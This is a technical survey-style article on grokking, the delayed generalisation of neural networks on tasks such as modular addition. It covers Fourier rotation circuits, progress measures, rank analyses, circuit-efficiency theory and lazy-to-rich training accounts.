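# Grokking as a sudden reorganisation of features, and the claim that flat basins keep features stable

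## What grokking is

Grokking is a pattern in neural network training. A network fits its training data but fails on unseen data for a long time, then comes to handle unseen data almost perfectly without any change to the data or training method. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described it in *Grokking*, based on experiments with small tables of arithmetic. They took the name from a verb in Robert Heinlein's science fiction that means to understand something completely.

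Unlike in grokking, performance on training data and on new data usually improves together. Practitioners tend to stop a run when performance is perfect on training data and has stalled on new data. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that stopping a grokking run early could mean missing a better solution.

### Addition modulo a prime

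The standard task is addition modulo a prime number p, where sums wrap round like hours on a clock. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 20 is 7, and there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 30% of these pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

Their network is a small transformer, the design behind today's language models. It receives a and b as symbols, with no information that they are numbers or that 5 comes after 4, and outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Hidden layers between the input and output turn the input into a long list of intermediate numbers, called the input's representation. A feature is a property of the input that the network computes in those layers and uses for its output. For modular addition, one useful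 feature is the position of a on a circle.

Training changes what the network computes by adjusting numbers called weights. The training loss measures the network's error on the training pairs as the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. The loss is about 4.7 if the network spreads the probability evenly over 113 answers, and zero if it is certain of the right one. Gradient descent calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the training loss, moves all the weights a little that way, and repeats this thousands of times. These updates don't use test accuracy, the share of unseen pairs on which the right answer gets the highest score.

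Weight decay also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, a thousandth in Nanda and colleagues' settings. At that rate, a weight that nothing else changed would lose over 60% of its size in 1,000 steps. Weight decay can still change the weights once the training loss is close to zero.

A low training loss does not show what a network has learned. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example using addition modulo 5. Suppose the training set holds three facts: 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table that stores these answers has zero training loss, and so does a network that has learned to add, but only the network gets 2 + 4 = 1 right. The lookup table is a memorising solution and the network is a generalising one. Gradient descent on the training loss alone does not directly favour either.

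In Nanda and colleagues' runs, the network learned the memorising solution first. Training accuracy quickly reached 100% while test accuracy stayed low. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

### The 2022 experiments

Power and colleagues had used a wider set of tables, built from a dozen binary operations, which are rules that combine two symbols into a third. The operations included addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, several polynomials modulo 97, and the composition of permutations of five objects (the group S5, with 120 elements). For each run, they trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights on a random fraction of the table's equations and left the remaining cells for it to fill in.

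In their best-known run, a network learned division modulo 97 from half the table. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. The network showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000, and test accuracy took close to a million steps to catch up. The researchers deliberately made this case extreme, switching off weight decay and extending the run to show how late generalisation can begin.

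The delay grew as the training set shrank. On S5, when the training set held 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. The time to fit the training set hardly changed and, if anything, fell. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. Grokking therefore appears when the training set is close to the smallest from which the network can generalise within the allotted steps.

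Of the training methods compared, weight decay helped most, more than halving the amount of data the network needed relative to most alternatives. But it is not part of the definition of grokking, because the division run grokked without it. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking in their own set-up without weight decay or a similar penalty. Any explanation of the delay has to account for both results.

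On some tables, the network never generalised within the budget of steps. One was x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where it failed even with 95% of the table to train on. It is impossible to say whether it would have generalised eventually. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) notes more generally that grokking is easy to recognise but hard to rule out, since nobody can train a network for ever.

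### Three conditions

A training run groks when it meets three conditions:

1. The network fits its training set, with accuracy at or near 100%.
2. Its performance on unseen data from the same source stays poor for a long time afterwards.
3. That performance then rises steeply to a high level.

Researchers have no agreed definition of how "long" the delay in grokking must be. *From Approximation to Emergence* divides the time at which test accuracy crosses some threshold by the time at which training accuracy crosses the same one. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) instead counts the epochs (passes through the training data) between 99% training accuracy and 98% validation accuracy, and calls grokking consistent when this gap is above zero in all ten repetitions. A run can have a clear gap but a small ratio. In a modular-addition run in *ExPLAIND* (2025), the network fitted its training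 data at around step 800 and reached 100% test accuracy at step 1,939, a ratio of only about 2.4, compared with roughly 1,000 in the division run. Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude that the definition is not strict, and that researchers treat a curve as more grokking-like when the gap is longer, the training accuracy is closer to perfect and the final rise is sharper.

The third condition, a sudden rise, is the least settled. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) leaves open whether it belongs in the definition. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, do not require it. They prove that a linear model trained by gradient descent with weight decay overfits early, generalises badly for long afterwards and eventually reaches an arbitrarily small error, but they do not address how steep the last stage is. Yet the steepness made the 2022 curves so striking, and descriptions of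 grokking as a phase transition depend on it.

### Three lookalikes

In double descent, performance on new data improves, gets worse and improves again. *Deep Double Descent for Time Series Forecasting* (2023) compares its two forms, one in which performance changes with training time and one in which it changes with the number of parameters in the model. The form over training time resembles grokking, but a network in double descent has already learned something useful about new data before it gets worse, whereas a grokking network is near chance until late. In the experiments of *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), double descent over training time was absent when all the labels were correct, as they are in the arithmetic tables, and grew as the share of wrong labels went from 10% to 20%.

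Grokking and double descent can overlap, however. In the division run, the test loss went through a double descent, although the accuracy did not. Davies and Langosco (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, propose that both come from one process, in which a network learns different patterns at different speeds. On their account, the patterns learned first help on new data in double descent but not in grokking.

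Abrupt learning looks like grokking if one sees only the test curve. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence, modulo 17, and drew 256 fresh sequences at every step. The loss sat on a plateau and then dropped suddenly. With no fixed training set to memorise, the network had nearly equal training and test loss throughout. This fails the first condition for grokking, because the network did as badly on its training data as on new data until the drop.

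The last lookalike, a jump produced by the way accuracy is measured, is harder to exclude because it can meet all three conditions. Accuracy counts a near miss as simply wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the probability of the right answer could climb from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question while accuracy stayed at zero, if one wrong answer remained slightly more probable. The same dispute exists about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the argument that many of these jumps vanish under a smoother metric.

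*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) describes a case in which grokking comes entirely from the threshold used to measure accuracy. One linear map, the teacher, produces the right outputs for random inputs, and a second, the student, learns to copy it from N examples with d input dimensions each. An answer counts as correct when its squared error is below a fixed cut-off. When there are more examples than dimensions, both losses fall smoothly towards zero, and at late times the test loss exceeds the training loss by a constant factor, 1/(1 − √λ)², where λ is d/N. At λ = 0.9 that factor is about 380. The training loss therefore passes the cut-off long before the test loss does, and the accuracy curves show grokking. The model doesn't change suddenly at either point, and it has no features to reorganise because it has no hidden layers.

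The loss curves can help distinguish these cases. In the linear model without weight decay, the test loss falls from the start. In the division run, the test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, which a cut-off on accuracy cannot produce. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) separates "grokking in loss" from "grokking in accuracy". A delay in both is better evidence of a change in the network than a delay in accuracy alone, though neither curve shows what the change is.

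### Images, reviews and molecules

The results so far all concern small, clean tables. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) found that ordinary data can also show grokking if the experimenter arranges for it. They did this mainly by multiplying the network's initial weights by a constant, so that training began with an unusually large weight norm (the overall size of the weights). Their explanation of the delay depends on this norm. They also reduced the size of the training sets.

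One network was trained on 1,000 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with larger initial weights than usual. It fitted the images quickly, but its test accuracy improved much later. A second network, trained on 1,000 film reviews from IMDb with initial weights six times the usual size, had overfitted within 100 steps. It began to generalise at around 1,000 steps, without the sharp jump seen in the arithmetic tasks. A third network learned to predict a property of molecules from 200 examples in the QM9 database. With initial weights three times the usual size, its test loss dropped sharply at around 10,000 steps. Neither the review network nor the molecule network showed grokking when its initial weights were the standard size.

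Liu and colleagues also used the method in reverse, starting the modular-addition network from smaller weights and holding the weight norm fixed. Training and test accuracy then rose together, and the delay almost disappeared.

These runs show that grokking does not require arithmetic, but they are weaker evidence that it occurs when nobody is trying to produce it. Jeffares and van der Schaar make this objection, writing that on data other than algorithmic tables, the studies that left initial weights at their normal size reported normal generalisation.

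### Language-model pretraining

The definition is even harder to apply to pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word-piece across a huge body of text. The model sees most of its data only once, so it has no small training set to fit repeatedly, and the tasks people care about differ from the one it trains on.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, adapted the first two conditions to this setting. They studied ten checkpoints (saved states) of OLMoE, an open 7-billion-parameter model, in four domains: mathematics, code, common sense and specialised science. They counted a training text as memorised from the step at which its loss became low and stayed low. They measured generalisation by benchmark scores after lightly fine-tuning each checkpoint to follow instructions.

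They found that the training loss levelled off at different times for different texts, and that there was no single moment at which the model grokked. Benchmark scores improved after the loss had levelled off on enough texts, and they improved later for mathematics and code than for the other two domains. They then grouped the training texts by when the model memorised them, grouped the benchmark questions by when it began to answer them consistently, and paired the groups by similarity of content. In the pairs they show, which are from mathematics, benchmark accuracy rose sharply well after the training loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts that the model had memorised later. They call this local grokking.

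The jump itself proves little, because grouping questions by the checkpoint at which the model first answers them consistently guarantees a jump at that checkpoint. The evidence is the length of the delay between memorising a text and answering the questions paired with it, and this measurement depends on how well the pairing matches texts to the questions they help with. "Memorised" also has a different meaning here than in earlier work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reach a low loss on a text before being trained on it, which earlier work might have counted as generalisation.

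Their other finding, which doesn't depend on that sorting by question, is that the routes texts take through OLMoE kept changing after the loss on those texts had settled. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, a model that sends each input through a few of its many sub-networks. Related texts came to share more of their route. This similarity correlated with benchmark scores at above 0.9 in absolute value, but each correlation used at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily over those checkpoints will correlate.

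Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear how much of the pattern comes from pretraining, and that Li and colleagues had no held-out set of matching examples. To address this, they trained small models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, and tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They separated the pairs whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from the rest. In five of the six grammatical patterns that passed their filters, the model reached 80% accuracy on the first group before the second, and random splits of the same size rarely produced as large a lead.

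This comparison is cleaner, but the effect is milder. Chance is 50% on this test, 80% is short of a perfect fit, and the whole experiment lasts only 2,000 steps, so the effect is best described as an analogue of grokking. On present evidence, pretraining has delays between learning particular examples and handling similar new ones, but not the long, model-wide delay seen in the arithmetic tasks. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds no demonstration that the numerical results from grokking experiments carry over to large-scale pretraining.

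The arithmetic tasks therefore remain the place to study the delay between when a network fits its training data and when it generalises. Training accuracy hardly changes during this delay, but the weights change so that the network computes something different. What inside the network gets reorganised?

A second question is whether the result of grokking lasts because it sits in a flat minimum, a setting of the weights around which the training loss rises only slowly as the weights move. Power and colleagues noticed that adding noise to training helped their networks generalise, and thought that the noise might favour such minima. If the generalising solution sits in one, its features might also survive noise in the weights, changed inputs or further training.

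## How the network's features change when it groks

Researchers know in detail what the reorganisation produces for modular addition. Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights of their trained transformer that it represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotation. The network does not yet do this when it first fits its training pairs. Once they knew the final method, the researchers could go back over the training run and see when it appeared.

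### Addition by rotation

If the numbers 0 to p − 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, adding b to a means starting at a and turning by b's angle, and sums wrap round automatically. The network uses several circles at once, each with its own frequency k. On each circle, every number lies k/p of a full turn beyond the one before, so a lies at the angle 2πka/p.

The calculation has three steps:

1. The first layer, called the embedding, turns a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles, for a few frequencies k.
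2. The middle layers combine these into the sine and cosine of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. The last layer gives each candidate answer c a score, the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over the chosen frequencies.

If c is right, a + b − c is a multiple of p, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. If c is wrong, the cosines differ and partly cancel. Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, which wraps round to 1. With frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the scores are:

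| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone would give the right answer the highest score, but the neighbouring answers, 0 and 2, would score 0.62 against its 1. For p = 113, the neighbours would score 0.998. Extra frequencies widen the lead because numbers that are close together on one circle are far apart on another. The transformer used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

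Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The last layer takes the five frequencies from ten directions in the hidden layer, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.7 from guessing uniformly. The formula is still an approximation, and explains 95% of the variance in the scores.

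Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave an explicit formula for the weights of a simpler network that does the same job. It has one hidden layer, in which each unit adds a cosine of a to a cosine of b and squares the result. This produces the wanted wave in a + b, along with unwanted waves in a − b, 2a and 2b. Gromov shifted each unit's two input cosines by random amounts and its output cosine by the sum of the two shifts. The wanted waves then line up across units and the unwanted ones nearly cancel, more completely as the hidden layer gets wider. Gradient descent found weights close to this formula, with or without weight decay. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the solution in such two-layer networks as a majority vote among frequencies.

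A transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 also shows a few clean frequencies, once the numbers are listed in an order that reveals how it turns multiplication into addition. Networks that learned multiplication had seemed to use all the frequencies at once, which *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces to the order in which earlier analyses listed the numbers. The right order comes from writing each number except 0 as a power of one fixed number and sorting by exponent. Modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up the fifth power, which is 5, the same as 12 modulo 7.

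### Progress before the test accuracy moves

Nanda and colleagues used two measures to follow the rotation calculation during training. Both split the network's output scores into waves of different frequencies. The restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies, so it is low once the rotation calculation works on its own. The excluded loss removes those five and keeps the rest. Computed on the training pairs, it stays low as long as the network can answer from memory.

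The two measures divide the run into three stages:

| Stage | Training steps | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network gradually changes how it computes its answers to the training pairs, although the answers stay the same. This change starts about 8,000 steps before the test loss drops. Test performance stays poor until then because the memorising part of the network still contributes wrong scores on unseen pairs. The restricted loss improves earlier because it leaves those scores out. The sum of the squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, which led Nanda and colleagues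 to link both stages to weight decay. However, Gromov's networks formed the same kind of features without weight decay.

In an earlier study, *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on addition modulo 53 and plotted its embeddings of the 53 numbers along the two directions in which they varied most. The plot showed no structure while the network fitted only its training pairs, and a ring when it generalised perfectly. They warned that such a projection can miss structure, so the ring may have begun to form before it became visible.

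Liu and Kitouni's team also showed why structure in the embeddings produces right answers on unseen pairs. Their simplest network adds the embeddings of its two inputs and decodes the result. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those of 6 and 8, a network that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 from its training set must also give 14 for 5 + 9. The team used such matches alone to predict the network's accuracy on the whole addition table, and the prediction agreed well with its real accuracy.

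The progress measures depend on knowing which frequencies the network will end up with, so Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when the test loss would drop. How closely each hidden unit follows a single frequency can be measured without that knowledge, but an increase does not show that a network will grok. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, found that this measure rises before grokking, but also in every network they trained that never grokked. Five of those networks had learned random labels, for which no generalising solution exists.

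Not every task shows hidden progress. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 300 snapshots of the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of spins that each point up or down. The network learned to tell ordered grids from disordered ones by using the grid's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring spins point in opposite directions. When the initial weights were large, the network grokked, but its hidden units tracked the energy no better at the end of the delay than at the beginning. The weights moved almost straight towards zero, as they would under weight decay alone. In the same paper's modular addition experiments, however, the Fourier features sharpened throughout the delay. Some other measure might reveal progress in the Ising network too, but so far the evidence for a gradual build-up comes from particular tasks.

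### Good features, badly used

A network can have useful features and still answer badly if its last layer uses them poorly. *Two Speeds of Learning* therefore treats the last layer as a readout and everything before it as an encoder, which produces the representation. To judge the representation, the researchers projected it onto fewer and fewer random directions and recorded the smallest number at which straight boundaries could still separate the classes at least half the time. This number, the critical dimension, is lower when the representation separates the classes more robustly.

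They applied the measure to modular addition, the composition of permutations, and sparse parity, in which the answer depends on the signs of three of 40 inputs. In every combination of task and network, the critical dimension fell substantially before test accuracy started to rise. By then, roughly 20 to 80% of its total fall on training inputs had taken place, and 5 to 50% of its fall on test inputs. Where the figure for test inputs was near 5%, nearly all of the fall came later, so "gradual" describes some of these runs much better than others.

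The readout was changing in ways that favoured the training data. The researchers measured how well its updates matched the correct labels on training inputs and on test inputs. The gap between the two was typically largest after the network had fitted its training set and before test accuracy rose, and then it faded. Control runs that did not grok had a much smaller gap. The network was already relearning its hidden features before it grokked, but the readout changed faster. These results count against a strict version of the idea that grokking is a switch from lazy training, in which the hidden features barely change, to rich training, in which the network relearns them.

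The same tools cast doubt on the best-known example of grokking in images, the MNIST run with large initial weights and 1,000 training images. The researchers repeatedly fitted a fresh readout to the network's representation during training. During the delay, the readout's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so the representation was getting worse. With normal initial weights and the full training set, both the delay and the deterioration disappeared. They conclude that the late improvement was an artefact of the training recipe, even though the accuracy curves look like grokking.

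The neural tangent kernel offers another way to examine a network's representation. For each pair of inputs, it measures how much a small training step on one would change the output for the other. Its strongest patterns indicate which features training can use most easily at that moment. In *Feature Learning Dynamics under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task*, Sanguino Baustiste, Bachmann and colleagues found that these patterns were spurious while the network was overfitting and later matched the inputs that determine the answer. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) recovered the Fourier features of modular addition from the kernel of a trained network.

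*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reviews this work and distinguishes whether the kernel has moved from whether it has moved towards the task. It cites a study by Zheng and colleagues in which the kernel moved substantially before test performance improved. Such movement shows that the network has left lazy training, but one has to inspect the patterns, as Lin did, to know what the network has learned.

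### Does simplification cause grokking?

The rotation calculation needs only a few directions in each weight matrix, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. The matrices should therefore become simpler as the network loses its memorising solution. The usual measure of this is the effective rank, which counts the directions a matrix uses. A matrix's singular values give the strength of its action along each direction. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives its share of the total, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares. If eight singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 8.

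Earlier studies found that effective rank falls around when test accuracy jumps, and some researchers proposed that a pressure towards simpler weights causes grokking. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by comparing runs that grokked at very different times. They trained 30 one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, of which 29 grokked. All 29 fitted their training data within 250 steps, but the onset of grokking, defined as the first step with 95% test accuracy, ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000. The effective rank of one of the main weight matrices fell most steeply about 900 steps after the onset, whether the onset was early or late. It fell by about 60% in transformers that grokked, compared with 15 to 23% in those that memorised without grokking.

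The fall therefore accompanies generalisation rather than memorisation, but it began on average about 1,900 steps before the onset, when test accuracy had already reached about 34%. A more direct count also fell. Preserving the network's outputs to within 10% required 27 to 53 directions in each matrix before the change and 8 to 13 afterwards. The embedding used about four frequencies, which would require eight directions.

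They then imposed a low rank from the start of training, which should make grokking happen earlier if simplification drives it. To cap the rank, they wrote a weight matrix as the product of two thinner ones. Because factoring the matrix changes the speed of training by itself, they compared each capped network with a control that was factored the same way but had no cap. The table shows how many runs out of five grokked and the average onset of grokking in those runs.

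| Maximum rank | Cap on the hidden layer's input weights | Cap on the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| No cap (control) | 5 of 5, step 14,100 | 5 of 5, step 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5, step 14,350 | 1 of 5, step 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5, step 16,312 | 4 of 5, step 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5, step 16,417 | 0 of 5 |
| 8 | 1 of 5, step 12,500 | 0 of 5 |

The finished solution needs only about 13 directions in the input weights and 8 in the embedding, so most of these caps on rank are high enough to allow it. In most cases, the caps still delayed or prevented grokking. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that the fall in rank is a signature of grokking, not its cause.

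With only five runs in each group, the detailed results are unreliable. For example, it is hard to explain why an embedding of rank 24 should grok more often than one of rank 32. Capping the rank from the first step also restricts how the network can search for a solution. The experiment shows that limiting the rank from the start does not help, but it does not establish whether losing directions late in training contributes to the final rise in accuracy.

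The second type of network in the study, a fully connected one trained on squared error, is better evidence that grokking can happen without simplification. It grokked at around step 12,600, and its effective rank began to fall only about 6,400 steps later. The number of directions its outputs depended on never fell, and went from about 122 out of 128 before the onset to 127 at the end.

### Grokking without new features

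Manning-Coe and colleagues found that networks learned the same kinds of features whether or not they grokked, which suggests that the delay before generalising does not produce special ones. The two sets of networks differed only in the size of their initial weights. In the Ising task, every unit in the final layer tracked the energy in both cases. In modular addition, both kinds of network learned Fourier features. The researchers scored each hidden unit by how far it concentrated on single frequencies, with about 0.5 for a unit that uses the sine and cosine of one frequency. The average score was 0.43 with grokking and 0.53 without.

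The researchers did find that some networks stored these features more efficiently. Some that had learned addition steadily could lose far more of their weights than networks that grokked before their accuracy fell. In one extreme setting, they could lose up to 95% of their weights for a 5% drop in accuracy. But this advantage disappeared when the researchers raised the number of examples per training step from 64 to 200, and it never appeared in the Ising task. The task therefore seems to determine which features a network learns, while grokking mainly affects when it learns them.

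Linear models are a harder test, because they have no hidden features to change. The proof by Xu and colleagues shows a delay in the squared error itself, so the delay can't be an artefact of a cut-off, as it could be in the example from Levi and colleagues. Their model computes a fixed list of features from each input and learns only how much weight to give each one. There are more features than training examples, so many combinations of these weights have no effect on the model's answers to the training examples. The random starting values of those combinations do affect its answers to new inputs, and only weight decay removes them. Each step multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the weight decay. If ηλ is 0.00001, halving them takes about 69,000 steps, however quickly the training error vanishes. A small enough λ can make the delay as long as one likes.

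Such delays do not require weight decay either. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, studied a linear classifier, which separates two classes by a flat boundary. Its weights set the boundary's tilt, and another number, the bias, shifts it sideways. Late in training, the bias responds mainly to the few training points nearest the boundary. If one class has more of these than the other, they push the boundary away from its best position. The bias stays bounded while the weights keep growing, so its influence eventually fades, but very slowly, because the weights grow only as the logarithm of the number of steps. This is a looser sense of delayed generalisation than the one used for arithmetic, because test accuracy only has to settle later than training accuracy and need not start near chance.

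*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* reports grokking in linear models and in Gaussian processes, which make predictions from the similarity between a new input and known ones. Adding irrelevant dimensions to the inputs can lengthen the delay before a model generalises. The delay alone is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned new features.

For modular arithmetic, there is good evidence that a model generalises only once it has learned new features. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) provides this evidence using kernel machines, without a neural network or gradient descent. Kernel machines predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs and cannot learn features by themselves, so the paper added feature learning as a separate step. Each round of the method fitted the kernel machine exactly to the training data, measured which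 directions in the input its outputs responded to most, and stretched the inputs along those directions for the next round.

The training loss was zero in every round, so it could not show progress. On arithmetic modulo 61, test accuracy stayed near zero for the first several rounds and then jumped to 100%. The test loss was also flat for about eight rounds, even when the researchers measured it only on the output for the right answer, so the jump cannot be explained by accuracy counting each answer as simply right or wrong. But the matrix that stretched the inputs changed gradually from the start. It developed blocks in which each row repeats the row above, shifted by one place, so the entry for two numbers depends on the distance between them around the ring. Mallinar and colleagues give theoretical evidence that this structure leads the kernel machine to the same Fourier calculation as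 Nanda and colleagues' transformer. For multiplication and division, the pattern appeared only after they reordered the numbers by exponent.

They then tested the features by supplying them in advance. Ordinary kernel machines, which do not learn features, easily learned modular arithmetic from inputs first transformed with random matrices of this shifted-row form. Neural networks trained on inputs transformed in the same way learned the task far faster than usual, as one would expect if most of the usual delay comes from finding these features.

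## Why generalisation comes late

If a network generalises on modular addition only once it has found the right features, we still need to explain why it can fit its training pairs without them and why it keeps changing after the training loss has almost vanished. Researchers have proposed weight decay, slow changes in hidden features, and rounding errors in computer arithmetic as possible causes. Each explanation fails to account for at least one experimental result.

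### Cheaper circuits

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) use "circuit" for a part of the network that turns inputs into answer scores by one method, such as looking up memorised pairs or adding angles. Even at 100% training accuracy, raising the scores of the right answers lowers the training loss, because it makes the network more certain. But higher scores need larger weights, and weight decay shrinks weights. A circuit is more efficient if it produces higher scores from the same weight norm, and training with weight decay gradually shifts strength to it from less efficient circuits. Varma, Shah and colleagues argue that grokking happens if the generalising circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn.

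Their toy model gives each circuit a strength w. In a network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ, so a circuit of strength w has a weight norm of w^(1/κ) × P, where P is its norm at strength 1. Suppose there are two layers, and P is 1 for the generalising circuit and 2 for the memorising one. Their squared norms are then w and 4w. On training pairs, both circuits add their strength to the score of the right answer. On unseen pairs, the generalising circuit supports the right answer and the memorising circuit a wrong one. For addition modulo 113, with a total strength of 10 and all other scores at zero, this gives:

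| Memorising strength | Generalising strength | Squared norm | Training loss | Test loss | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 40 | 0.005 | 10.0 | wrong |
| 6 | 4 | 28 | 0.005 | 2.3 | wrong |
| 4 | 6 | 22 | 0.005 | 0.3 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.005 | right |

The training loss is the same in every row, so only weight decay moves the network down the table. The transfer can be gradual, but the answers flip when the two strengths cross. With κ = 1, the squared norms would be w² and 4w², and the mixture with the smallest total squared norm would keep some memorisation, with 2 units of strength against 8 for generalisation.

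Varma and colleagues made the generalising circuit slow to learn by writing each circuit's strength as the product of two numbers. The gradient on either number is proportional to the other, so a circuit that starts with small numbers grows slowly. In their simulation, the generalising circuit did not grow noticeably until about step 2,500, and then it replaced the memorising one. It never grew when they made it less efficient, and the delay disappeared when both circuits learned at the same speed. The simulation assumes that the generalising circuit is slow to learn, and the paper leaves open why it takes real networks so long.

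A network that memorises needs larger weights to produce the same scores with each extra training pair, while a network that can add already handles the new pair. Below some critical data size, memorising should therefore need smaller weights than adding. Varma and colleagues checked the premise with networks that could only memorise, because their labels were random, and with networks whose scores came almost entirely from the rotation calculation. To produce the same scores, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the data grew, and the others did not. The results varied widely between random seeds.

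The critical size implies that a network that has grokked should stop generalising if it continues training on too few pairs. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole addition table and then on part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. This follows from the theory, because the critical size depends only on which circuit is more efficient. Training from scratch near the critical size sometimes led to "semi-grokking", in which test accuracy rose late, but only to a middling level, 83% in one run. At least 6 of 200 runs ended this way.

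Ungrokking is the best evidence for circuit efficiency, because Varma and colleagues predicted it before they looked for it. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* provides the strongest evidence against the theory as a general explanation. A two-layer network learned addition modulo 23 from 90% of the pairs, using plain gradient descent on squared error without weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm rose. Squared error gives the outputs fixed targets, so the norm cannot have risen because training kept pushing scores higher. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits.

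### From fixed features to learned ones

The same run has a natural explanation in terms of lazy and rich training. As long as the weights w stay near their starting point w₀, the network's output is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) lists how much the output for input x would change with each weight. It acts as a fixed set of features, as in a linear model. If the network's output is multiplied by a large number α, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the data, so the features hardly change. Large initial weights have a similar effect, which would explain the delays that Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced on images and film reviews. *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (2025) treats grokking as a case of poor initialisation, with weights too large relative to the targets.

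On this account, grokking needs a lazy start, initial features that suit the task badly, and an intermediate amount of data. There must be enough data for the network to learn better features, but not so much that it can fit the data only by generalising. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* illustrates this with a quadratic function of D inputs. The number of examples needed to learn it is proportional to D² for a model with fixed features and to D for a network that learns features. Networks can grok when the number of examples is between these two amounts.

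Raising α lengthened the delay on this task, and lowering it removed the delay. Lowering α also made grokking fade in the MNIST run with large initial weights and in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, without any change to the initial weights. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between changing features and rising test accuracy, because the researchers changed the laziness directly.

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves why fixed features fail on modular addition. The inputs are arbitrary symbols, and shuffling their names would not change how well standard training from random weights works. A model with this symmetry and fixed features needs to train on at least a constant fraction of all p² input pairs to generalise, however large the modulus p is. Two-layer networks that fit the data without any large individual weight need a fraction that shrinks roughly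 as 1/p^(1/3). In the paper's experiments, the neural tangent kernel barely changed before the network fitted its training pairs and changed drastically afterwards. Starting from smaller weights closed the gap between training and test accuracy.

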